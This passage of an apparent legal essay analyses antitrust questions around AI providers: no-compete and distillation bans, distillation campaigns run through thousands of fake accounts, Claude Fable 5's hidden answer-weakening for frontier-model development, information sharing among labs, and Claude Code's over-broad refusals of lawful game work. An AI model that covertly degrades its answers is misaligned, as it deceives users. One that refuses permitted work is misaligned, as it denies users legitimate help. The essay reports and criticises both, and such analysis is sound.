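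Many of the arbitration clauses exempt disputes about intellectual property. A provider could therefore take a customer to court for copying its software while the customer's complaint about the ban went to arbitration. It is less clear whether a court or an arbitrator would hear a dispute over distillation, because a provider that owns no copyright in its model's answers may struggle to argue that the dispute is about intellectual property.

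Public authorities can still sue, since they never agreed to arbitrate. But Newman and Sawicki note that American federal agencies bring at most a few dozen antitrust cases in a typical year, while private plaintiffs file hundreds. An agency that brings so few cases is unlikely to bring one over a clause that has kept a few small toolmakers from using Claude.

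## Do copying and safety concerns justify the ban?

Concerns about copying can justify a ban on training rival models with a provider's answers, but they do little to justify Anthropic's ban on rival applications. Safety concerns also support limits on copying, although American courts reject the argument that competition itself is too dangerous to allow. A provider acting alone needs these defences only if a customer first proves that the ban harms competition. Providers that agreed with each other to refuse a customer would face much greater legal risk, even if they had good reasons.

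### Copying as free riding

Free riding means benefiting from another firm's spending without paying for it. Courts accept preventing it as a reason for some restrictions, because firms spend less on things that others can use for nothing. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Continental T. V., Inc. v. GTE Sylvania Inc.* (1977). In 1962 Sylvania had 1% to 2% of American television sales. It decided to sell through fewer and better shops, each of which could sell Sylvania sets only from an approved location, and by 1965 its share was about 5%. Continental, a dealer in San Francisco, moved some of its sets to a new shop in Sacramento against Sylvania's wishes, and Sylvania soon ended its franchise. The trial judge told the jurors that such limits were illegal however reasonable they were, and the jury awarded Continental $591,505, which the court tripled.

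The Supreme Court overruled the precedent behind that instruction and applied the rule of reason instead, partly because of free riding. A shop that demonstrates and repairs televisions has higher costs than one that does neither. Customers can compare sets in the first shop and buy for less from the second, until the first stops its demonstrations and every dealer sells fewer sets. A manufacturer can prevent this by limiting how many shops compete to sell its product.

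AI providers have much more to lose than Sylvania's dealers did. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, according to Just Security.

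Collecting a model's answers is cheap compared with training the model. If the average exchange used 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, all 16 million would cost about $700,000 at the October 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5. Exchanges ten times as long would cost about $7 million, while training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions. The distiller still has to pay for its own training, though. The result depends on the distiller's computing power as well as on how many answers it collects, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

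A customer accused of free riding can reply that it paid for every answer. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a free-riding defence for a similar reason. The National Basketball Association had limited how many Chicago Bulls games the television station WGN could broadcast nationally, and argued that the broadcasts exploited the league's promotion of basketball. The court reasoned that free riding is not a problem when a firm can charge for the benefit, as the league could.

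An AI provider could likewise charge more for answers that customers use in training, but it would have to know which answers those were. A customer who wants advice and one who wants to copy the model may send the same question, and both pay the same price per token. Without a ban, the provider might have to raise that price for everyone, so a ban on training rival models is a reasonable response.

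The ban mainly restrains customers who obey the terms, and it does less against the worst offenders. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three Chinese companies were breaking its rules by getting access at all. A clause in the terms is unlikely to deter a company that is already using fake accounts.

Technical defences are a possible narrower alternative to a ban, but they may not be effective enough on their own. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive requests aimed at one ability, checks some kinds of account more strictly, and caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Detection is difficult, however, because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, every common method of distillation also has innocent uses. For example, a developer may test a product by asking a strong model to grade a weaker model's answers and explain the grades, and those explanations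 are also good training data. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, suggests that providers could fully protect their models' reasoning only by making the models much less capable. If so, technical defences alone would not be "virtually as effective" as a ban, as the Ninth Circuit requires of an alternative.

A provider could still narrow the ban itself. OpenAI exempts models that mainly sort data and that the customer does not sell. This exception does OpenAI little harm because such a model is no substitute for GPT. Anthropic's terms contain no similar exception.

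### Applications built on a model

The free-riding argument is weaker against applications. A toolmaker whose product runs on Claude pays for each answer for as long as people use the product. The toolmaker never acquires anything that could replace Claude.

Anthropic's best argument would be that it needs profits from applications to pay for its models. Suppose it sells API access cheaply because it expects most of its profit to come from Claude Code. If toolmakers use that access to win over Claude Code's customers, Anthropic may have to charge every API customer more, including hospitals and banks that don't compete with its products. But Anthropic could avoid this by setting an API price that covers its costs, and Cursor already paid so much for Claude that it struggled to match Claude Code. OpenAI and Google also have applications to protect, and they sell access without such a ban.

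The *Sylvania* ruling also offers less support here. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished intrabrand competition, among dealers selling one manufacturer's product, from interbrand competition, between manufacturers, and called interbrand competition "the primary concern of antitrust law." Sylvania reduced competition among its own dealers to compete better with RCA, which had as much as 70% of the market, and it left the dealers free to sell other makes. Anthropic's ban restricts interbrand competition directly, since rival coding tools compete with Claude Code. A ban on distillation does this too, but it protects the spending that produces new models. A ban on rival applications offers customers much less in return.

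The ban would not stop the free riding that may have helped Cursor. Anthropic says Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude were partly about coding, and Cursor built its Composer model on Moonshot's Kimi. If Anthropic's accusation of copying is right, Cursor may have gained some of Claude's abilities from a model that anyone can download without accepting Anthropic's terms.

A customer could use Claude to imitate Claude Code. Anthropic could deal with that through the rule already in its terms against reverse engineering and duplicating its software. That rule protects the work Anthropic put into Claude Code without stopping a customer from designing a different coding tool.

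### Fable 5's hidden limits

Providers also defend limits on copying as a safety measure. They train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A distilled copy may acquire a model's abilities without learning to refuse such requests, and if its maker publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum made this argument on February 23, 2026.

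In June Anthropic went further and limited how much its newest model would help people develop rival models. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, is a public version of a model whose hacking ability Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without restrictions. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests for risks. Anthropic explained at the launch that if the classifiers detected hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and Anthropic would tell the user about the switch.

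Anthropic disclosed one further limit only on page 13 of a 319-page safety document. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. Fable would still answer requests about "frontier LLM development," meaning the development of the most advanced language models, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic's examples of this work were the first stage of training, the systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations while it ran, or add a small set of parameters trained to weaken its answers.

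Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but the effect on those organisations could have been large. Suppose 10,000 organisations send 100 requests each. The limits would weaken 300 of the million answers, and if all 300 went to ten organisations, each would get 30 weakened answers out of 100. AI developers probably send more requests than the average customer, so the true share was likely lower, but the overall figure is a poor measure of how the limits affected a competitor.

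Anthropic's stated reason for the limits was that Claude might speed up AI development in general. It feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards," though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that the limits would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms." Anthropic was therefore using its software to enforce its no-compete clause. Elsewhere in its revised *System Card* (2026), the company calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards."

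Critics objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (reported with other reactions in Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research, so the most advanced company would pull further ahead of its competitors. Lambert called the hidden limits "appalling," and some safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic also objected.

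Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after the release. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that Opus 4.8 would openly answer flagged requests and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. According to Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy was that users can test a visible limit until they find a way around it, so it has to be broad, whereas a hidden limit can be narrow and affect few innocent requests.

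That explanation is plausible, but the hidden version was worse for competition in that a developer who gets a deliberately poor answer may not realise it, and may spend weeks on a bad design or abandon a good one. A developer who gets a refusal can take the question to GPT or Gemini.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company justified it partly by its ban on building competing AI systems, which it called standard in the industry, and partly by national security, because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports Brookings fellow Kyle Chan's view that Chinese developers might find it nearly impossible to use Fable to speed up their own models.

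The visible limit now also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. These requests currently fall back to Opus 5. Anthropic charges for them even if it blocks them before Fable produces any answer.

### Safety arguments in court

The main precedent against safety defences is the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *National Soc. of Professional Engineers v. U.S.* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to submit competitive bids, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners on design and so endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that a defendant cannot use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself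 is harmful. The court relied on this ruling in *Alston* (2021) when it refused to give college sports special treatment.

The engineers' restraint was horizontal, because the society's members were competitors who had agreed not to compete on price. A client turned down by one engineer could not get a bid from another member. After the ruling, each engineer could still individually decline to bid. Quinn (1980) explained to fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that the ruling did not require bidding and only stopped the society from prohibiting it.

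An AI provider's ban is a restriction by a supplier on its own customers, and courts have been more willing to consider safety in such cases. In a footnote to *Sylvania*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that manufacturers may have legitimate reasons to control how others sell and service their products, since the law increasingly holds manufacturers responsible for safety and quality. The engineers also lost without a detailed study of their market because their agreement obviously harmed competition, whereas an AI provider's customer would have to prove such harm.

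A court would probably treat Anthropic's two safety arguments differently. It could weigh the argument that distilled copies lose their protections against misuse, because that concerns the safety of something made from Anthropic's product. The argument that helping rivals would make AI advance too fast, which Anthropic mainly relied on for Fable's limits, is much closer to the engineers' claim that competition itself is dangerous. A court might therefore reject it as a defence of the no-compete clause. Anthropic could probably still keep the limits, since a firm acting alone may generally refuse to help a competitor.

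Anthropic's strongest reply is that it worries only about developers without adequate safeguards. In that case, a narrower rule would give full access to developers who can show that they have them. Anthropic already does something similar in other risky areas. It gives vetted cybersecurity organisations a version of the model without the hacking limits, and it has announced a similar programme for biologists. On its help page, Anthropic mentions plans to widen access for cyberdefence and biology, but no programme for developers of rival models. Vetting these developers might be difficult because Anthropic would be judging its competitors' safety practices, but an independent body could do it.

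The scope of the limits is also unclear. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between developing advanced language models and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry. A university team studying how training makes models deceptive might need the same training software as a company building a rival to Claude. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build advanced language models even if its motives are partly competitive, though he calls its original approach a serious mistake.

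Concerns about copying and safety do not support a ban on rival applications. A legal research tool that runs on Claude has Claude's safeguards, and a rival coding tool does not teach anyone to train a model. Fable's limits show that Anthropic can restrict the requests it considers dangerous without forbidding customers to sell competing software.

### Sharing warnings about distillation

The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*). In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities technical signs of distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation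 that violated their terms. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a think-tank brief, adds that they plan to report such attempts publicly. American officials estimate that the country's AI companies lose billions of dollars in revenue a year to distillation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

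The companies have a good reason to cooperate on detection. Distillers often reach Claude through resellers that spread their traffic over thousands of accounts and several cloud platforms, and open a new account whenever a provider closes one. Anthropic found one network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. Each provider sees only its own part of a network, so sharing information about payment methods or patterns of requests can expose accounts that look innocent on their own. Other companies' observations helped Anthropic identify who was behind some of the campaigns.

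The Supreme Court's decision in *Cement Manufacturers* (1925) supports them. Cement manufacturers used to promise builders enough cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some builders made the same deal with several manufacturers for one job, and took all the cement if the price rose. The manufacturers' trade association sent people to check how much cement each job needed and shared the results. The Court held that sellers may exchange information to protect themselves from fraud if each remains free to decide what to do about it. Using twenty thousand fake accounts is a similar deception.

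### When sharing becomes a joint refusal

The legal danger begins when the companies agree on what to do with the information. In the 1930s, American dress designers in the Fashion Originators' Guild agreed not to sell to shops that also sold cheaper copies of their designs. Neither copyright nor patent law protected most of the designs, just as copyright probably does not protect a model's answers. Guild members sold more than 60% of the dresses that wholesaled for at least $10.75. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott and held that the agreement would not have been justified even if copying had been illegal in every state.

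If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that any customer caught distilling one company's model would lose access to all three, they would be acting much like the guild. The three receive 95% of American companies' spending on model access, according to Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have not condemned every joint refusal automatically, but they are most likely to do so when the firms have market power or control something that rivals need to compete. The three providers would argue that open-weight models give customers a real alternative, but their combined share would make the agreement risky to defend. A good cause would not save it either, since in 1990 the Supreme Court held that a boycott by lawyers who represented poor defendants was illegal, although they aimed partly to improve that representation.

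No published evidence shows such an agreement among the AI companies. Consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), but that case concerns dealings between rivals, not their contracts with customers.

An agreement does not have to be written down. Suppose Anthropic warns OpenAI that a startup seems to be distilling Claude, and OpenAI examines its own records, finds the same pattern and closes the startup's account. That is probably lawful, because OpenAI had its own evidence and reason to act. If OpenAI found nothing and closed the account anyway because Google had promised to do the same, the three companies would be boycotting the startup. Joint monitoring can also be part of an illegal agreement. In *General Motors* (1966), car dealers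 in Los Angeles, their associations and the manufacturer worked together to stop other dealers from selling through discount stores, and jointly paid for shoppers to check that those dealers had stopped. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal per se.

The companies could reduce the risk by sharing technical signs of fraud rather than lists of customers to refuse, and by each doing its own investigation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that such arrangements be precisely scoped. They should also exclude prices, product plans and customers' growth, which are irrelevant to detecting a distiller and could help the companies coordinate as sellers.

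AI companies that warn each other about customers would need a narrower test than whether a customer has violated one company's terms. Anthropic's terms forbid building competing products as well as distillation, so a warning could concern a startup that had only used Claude to write a rival coding tool. If OpenAI and Google acted together on that warning, the startup would lose access to models whose own terms allow it to build the tool.

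## What if the rule protects someone else's application?

A provider can also limit copying to protect software that other companies make. Anthropic did this in late October 2026, when it instructed Claude Code not to recreate specific existing games. American competition law probably allows a provider to adopt such a rule on its own, even though Anthropic's rule protects games more broadly than copyright does. A provider that sold the same protection to one software maker would run more legal risk, and selling it to several competing makers could amount to organising a cartel.

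### Anthropic's rule on games

By August 2026, players were posting playable demos resembling *Call of Duty* and *Counter-Strike*, with titles such as "Claude of Duty." Many said they had made them by prompting Claude Opus 5 or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026). Others altered existing games. *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* (Bhutia, 2026) describes a project that let Spider-Man swing through the Gotham of a Batman game, and versions of *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* that run in a web browser.

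Studios began to worry about games they had not yet released. Digital Sun Games cancelled a public test because it feared imitation, according to 3DM's *Anthropic调整Claude Code指令 限制复刻特定既有游戏* (2026). Extortionists threatened to turn other developers' demos into complete games before the developers could finish their own (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*).

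Around October 27, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request. The first is an instruction to build original games, games in a genre, and games that use the user's own designs and assets. The second reads "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game" and applies "even if it is renamed or called original." *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) quotes a post according to which Anthropic sent the text from its own servers and users had no setting to turn it off.

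Anthropic had not announced the change when a user published the wording on October 30. Addy Osmani, an Anthropic engineer, then confirmed it and explained that "using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy." *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) includes his full post.

The best-documented complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who builds personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude Code began refusing this work and that Anthropic's support bot said the policy had no exceptions. The owner objected that the rule could not distinguish piracy from "commissioned professional work for a game's owner." But "owner" is ambiguous here, because a client who owns a copy of a wargame has no right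 to reproduce its map and artwork unless they also own the copyright. One commenter made a similar point.

The refusals were also inconsistent. Claude kept building the wargames after the rule reportedly arrived, and stopped only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected them.

Read literally, the rule also covered recreations that don't threaten anyone's sales. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, wanted a very hard task, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 rebuild the card games *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro* as text-only programs. The results were mostly playable but somewhat broken (METR, 2026). Bhutia cites an estimate that about 87% of games launched before 2010 are "critically endangered." Hobbyists keep some of them playable by rebuilding them for modern machines. Anthropic's own 2026 developer conference included a talk on reviving a 1999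 online game with Claude Code, Easterly's *Era Online* (2026).

Anthropic loosened the rule about a week after introducing it. Osmani conceded that it had been too broad and had blocked projects that Claude should have built. Since version 2.1.317 of Claude Code, users may name an existing game to explain how a new one should play, according to 凤凰网's *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026). If a user asks for a copy, Claude still refuses and offers to build an original game that feels similar.

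The two sentences mention only games, so they do not stop anyone from asking Claude Code to imitate an accounting program. They are also part of Claude Code's prompt for one model, Opus 5.5, so a developer who uses that model through the API with other software probably would not encounter them. However, Anthropic's policy against infringing intellectual property is not limited to games. Users also reported that Claude was refusing harmless reverse engineering of other software, but the game rule may not be the cause, since Constantin notes that Claude's separate hacking safeguards had blocked some game developers' security work.

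### What the law lets a cloner copy

American copyright protects a program's code and a game's artwork, music and text. It does not protect ideas, systems or methods of operation, which include the rules of a game and what a program does. In 2012 a federal judge in New Jersey applied this distinction to Xio Interactive, which had deliberately copied *Tetris* for the iPhone. Xio was free to make a game in which falling pieces fit together and completed lines disappear, but it infringed by also copying how *Tetris* looks, including the style of the pieces and the dimensions of the board.

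A cloner may sometimes copy code as well. Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers copied Sega's game programs in full and translated them back into readable form to learn what the console required, then wrote their own games. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the functional parts of the code and no other way to reach them. The court also observed that the copying had given the public more games to choose from.

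The Supreme Court went further in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java, a programming system that Oracle owned, into Android. The lines were mostly labels that programmers use to call ready-made functions, and Google wrote its own code for the functions themselves. Copying the labels let programmers who knew Java write Android apps without learning new ones. The court assumed that copyright covered the labels but held that Google's copying was fair use.

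Accolade and Google both copied to make something new that worked with an existing system. Someone who puts *Vice City* in a browser keeps the original's story, characters and art, so these rulings would not help them much.

| What the user asks Claude Code to build | United States copyright law | Rule in late October | Rule since early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new game in a familiar genre | Lawful | Allowed | Allowed |
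| A new game that borrows the rules of a named game | Generally lawful | Sometimes refused | Allowed |
| A copy of a named game's play, with new code and art | Often lawful if it looks different enough | Refused | Refused, with an original game offered |
| A copy with the original's art or characters | Usually unlawful without permission | Refused | Refused |

The third row shows where Anthropic protects more than copyright does. A small studio may lawfully write its own version of a successful puzzle game and sell it for less, as long as it uses its own art and name, but Claude Code will not help if the studio says plainly that it wants to do this. Since November the difference has been fairly small, because the studio can describe the same rules and ask for an original game.

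Other laws can protect what copyright leaves open. A patent can cover a function for about 20 years, and trademark law prevents a seller from passing off a copy as the original. The original's licence can also restrict a competitor. World Programming studied licensed copies of SAS Institute's statistics software, then wrote a program that did the same job. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright in a program does not cover its functions, and that a licence cannot forbid a lawful user to study how the program works. An American jury nevertheless found that World Programming had broken its licence and obtained it by fraud, and in 2017 the Fourth Circuit upheld damages of about $79 million.

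Anthropic has an understandable reason to refuse more than the law forbids. A one-line request doesn't show whether the user has a licence, and a publisher might sue Anthropic for helping an infringer. But a simple rule also burdens developers who have every right to their projects and, in turn, players who would have bought a cheaper or better imitation. The Conflict Simulations owner proposed a process for professionals to verify their rights, which would reduce that burden. Osmani made a more modest offer, inviting developers to send him wrongful refusals.

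### A provider's own policy

A section 1 claim against the game rule would lack an agreement. Customers accept Anthropic's policy against infringement, but they do not promise to avoid lawful imitation, which Claude declines to help with. The rule is therefore much closer to a seller's own choice of what to supply, which *Colgate* protects, than to Anthropic's ban on competing products.

Section 2 would not help the developer either, unless Anthropic had a monopoly and was using the rule to protect or extend it. Anthropic sells no games, so a cheap copy of a shooter takes no sales from it. Anthropic loses some revenue whenever Claude refuses a paying customer, which gives it a reason to keep the rule narrow. But it may gain subscribers when it stops a customer from building a rival to Claude Code.

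Developers can also turn to other models, such as DeepSeek's, which some used for the August demos. If the other large providers adopted the same rule, developers would have fewer good alternatives. But parallel rules that providers adopt without an agreement are generally lawful under section 1.

### A promise to a paying partner

The position would change if a provider sold this protection. In a hypothetical example, an accounting program has 100,000 subscribers who pay $30 a month, and AI tools make it easy to write programs that do the same job. The program's maker expects these imitations to force its price down to $20, which would cost it $12 million a year even if every subscriber stayed. The provider earns $2 million a year from the developers who write the imitations. If the maker pays the provider $5 million a year to have its model refuse to help write them, both companies gain,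 and the subscribers pay $12 million a year more than they otherwise would.

This contract would be a vertical agreement under section 1. Developers whom the model turned away could sue even though they had signed nothing. They would still have to show harm to competition, which is hard while GPT, Gemini or an open-weight model could write the program instead. For the same reason, the application's maker would gain little from a promise that covers only Claude, since imitators could switch to GPT. It would want promises from all the leading providers, and if the providers coordinated their answers, they would risk being held liable for a joint refusal to deal, as the dress designers' guild was.

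A narrower promise would be much easier to defend. Suppose the software maker gives the provider its unpublished designs so that the model can operate the program for users. The software maker could reasonably forbid the provider to use those designs to help anyone else, because it might not share them otherwise. Such a term supports the partnership and leaves other developers free to imitate what they can see. A promise to refuse all requests for accounting software would go far beyond that purpose.

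An AI company can also correct its own policy more easily than a promise it has made to another company. Anthropic rewrote its game rule within about a week of developers' complaints. If it had sold the rule to a publisher, it would have needed the publisher's consent to change it, and the publisher might well have preferred the broad version.

The provider might instead promise not to launch a rival application itself. That promise would be riskier under antitrust law if the provider already sold one or was likely to, because the two companies would then be competitors. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies had competed to sell bar exam courses in Georgia. One agreed to leave the state in return for a share of the other's revenue, and the price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face. An AI provider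 that dropped its own accounting tool in exchange for a share of a partner's subscription revenue would be doing much the same thing.

### Promises to several rivals

Several makers of accounting software might want the same protection. If each negotiated its own contract with the provider, a court would normally examine each contract as a separate vertical agreement. If the makers signed because they knew the others were signing, the court could find a horizontal agreement among them, organised by the provider. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The common supplier or customer is the hub, its separate contracts are the spokes, and the rivals' understanding with one another is the rim.

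The leading example is *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000). In the early 1990s, warehouse clubs such as Costco were selling toys at much lower mark-ups than Toys "R" Us, which had about 20% of American toy sales. The chain persuaded the big toy makers to sell the clubs only special products or bundles, so that shoppers could not easily compare prices. The makers were reluctant to lose fast-growing customers to competitors, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them that everyone would take part. The Federal Trade Commission found a horizontal agreement among at least seven of the makers, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld its decision. Mattel's sales to the clubs fell from more than $23 million in 1991 to $7.5 million in 1993.

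The judges inferred the agreement largely because each toy maker was acting against its own interest unless its rivals did the same. They also rejected the chain's argument that the clubs were free riding on its advertising and displays, because the toy makers were already paying the chain for those services.

Any software maker might want protection from imitators whatever the others did, so buying it would not obviously be against the maker's own interest. But protection for one accounting program is worth much less if newcomers can copy a competing program and sell the copy cheaply. A maker might therefore pay only if its main rivals paid too, and ask the provider whether they had signed. A provider that answered, and used that information to win the next contract, would be doing roughly what Toys "R" Us did.

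The inference would be even stronger if each maker also promised not to use the model to imitate the others. A software company that can copy a competitor's best new feature in an afternoon gives up an advantage by agreeing not to, so it would be foolish to agree unless its competitors did too. Customers would lose the improvements that rivals normally copy from each other, and a court might condemn the arrangement without a full study of the market.

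Similar contracts alone do not prove an agreement among the software makers. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Guitar Center, a large chain of music shops, organised a conspiracy among guitar makers. The makers had adopted similar limits on advertised prices under pressure from the chain, but each could have done so for its own reasons. A developer suing an AI provider in California would need evidence such as a message telling one software maker what another had agreed to.

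A provider can avoid most of this risk by writing a single anti-cloning rule that covers every application and deciding its scope alone. It can still hear complaints from individual software makers, as long as its response to one does not depend on what the others do.

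## Should AI providers have to treat their customers alike?

A duty to treat similar customers alike would protect application developers better than American antitrust law does, but the case for a broad duty is weak as long as a developer that loses access to one model can buy access to another. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, proposed such a duty in January 2026. A bill in the US Senate would impose a related duty on the largest online platforms. The bill would not cover Anthropic at its current size, although Anthropic is the only one of the three leading providers that bans competing applications.

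### The neutrality proposal

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), the Vanderbilt proposal, adapts net neutrality, the principle that a company selling internet access should not favour some websites over others. The legal scholar Tim Wu proposed that principle in 2003, but English courts have imposed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, and the US Congress applied versions of it to railways in 1887 and telephone companies in 1934.

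The proposed rule would bar companies that sell access to foundation models from unreasonably discriminating between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. The rule would also cover customers that the provider owns, has invested in or works with as a partner. For example, OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal software companies. Ramzanali and Rajan offer no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but they cite an FTC finding that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a partner that develops models.

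Their sample legislation would also bar providers from charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once, and from making them take unrelated products with a model. A provider could not serve its affiliates first when computing power was short. It could not use a customer's non-public business information to compete with that customer's application. This rule would probably protect the billing and usage data that providers' contracts leave unprotected. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

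Providers could still refuse companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or appear on American sanctions, export-control or security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also want providers to be able to act against fraud and security threats, but their sample text is badly worded. Read literally, it frees providers from any duty to prevent such abuse but does not let them turn away a suspicious customer.

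The sample text also covers too many companies. It sets no minimum company size, and it defines a foundation model as almost any AI component that produces outputs from inputs. A small firm that sells banks a model for predicting loan defaults would have to publish every discount. Congress could easily fix both problems, and Ramzanali and Rajan present the text only as a starting point for legislators.

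### A rival coding tool under the rule

Suppose a startup sells a coding tool that runs on Claude and competes with Claude Code. Under a rule requiring AI providers to treat similar customers alike, Anthropic could still improve and advertise Claude Code, charge more for faster service, and give volume discounts that any similar customer could get. It could not close the startup's account for competing while it kept serving similar tools that posed no competitive threat. Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing Windsurf's access.

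The sample text does not mention the no-compete clause, so its effect on that clause is less clear. Anthropic could argue that its ban already treats customers alike, because none may build a competing product. If that argument succeeded, the rule would achieve little, so a regulator would probably ask which customers the ban burdens. The same question would arise for OpenAI's and Google's bans on competing models, since the text has no express exception for distillation.

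An equal-price rule would also be hard to enforce against a provider's own product. Suppose the average subscriber to a provider's coding tool pays $20 a month and uses model time that costs the provider $10 to supply but would cost a developer $25. The provider could charge its own coding division the full $25. The division would lose $5 per subscriber and the model business would gain $15, so the company would still make $10. A competing startup would also pay $25 and could not match the $20 subscription without losing money. To prevent this, the rule would also have to limit how low retail prices could go, like the European test for a margin squeeze, and programmers might then pay more for the provider's tool.

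The provision on computing power has a clearer effect. If customers wanted 120 units of capacity and the provider had 100, it could give each customer five-sixths of what it wanted. A coding tool that wanted 60 units would get 50, and a rival that wanted 30 would get 25. But the provision protects rivals only against favouritism towards the provider's affiliates, and Anthropic could argue that Claude Code is its own product, not an affiliate or a customer. Legislators would have to extend the provision to a provider's own applications, which are the main reason for the rule.

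### Who decides which customers are similar?

The sample legislation does not define "similarly situated." Anthropic would make the first decision, and a startup that disagreed would have to complain. Ramzanali and Rajan leave Congress to choose the enforcer, which could be the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency. They suggest that state attorneys general and private parties might also be able to sue.

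The proposed neutrality rule is based on the 1934 law for telephone companies, which forbids unreasonable discrimination between customers of a "like" service. Courts applying that law ask whether the services are alike, whether the company treats them differently and whether the difference is reasonable. The neutrality rule compares customers instead, which gives providers more room to justify treating them differently. A hospital and a toolmaker that each buy a million tokens from Claude receive the same service, but Anthropic could argue that the customers are very different.

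Cursor shows how difficult it could be to compare customers. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI could have argued that Cursor was no longer similar to an independent toolmaker, because OpenAI believed that SpaceX's companies had broken their contracts. A regulator would have had to accept this argument and allow the cut-off, or reject it and force OpenAI to supply a company that OpenAI suspected of planning to distil its models. Either decision could easily have taken longer than the few months between new models.

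### Four ways to adopt a rule

Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a federal statute because it would bind the whole industry at once. Brookings also calls for a new law, because American antitrust law generally lets even a monopolist refuse to supply a rival. It considers such a law unlikely in the current political climate. Brookings would let model providers sell applications, because the providers' skills benefit customers, especially in coding.

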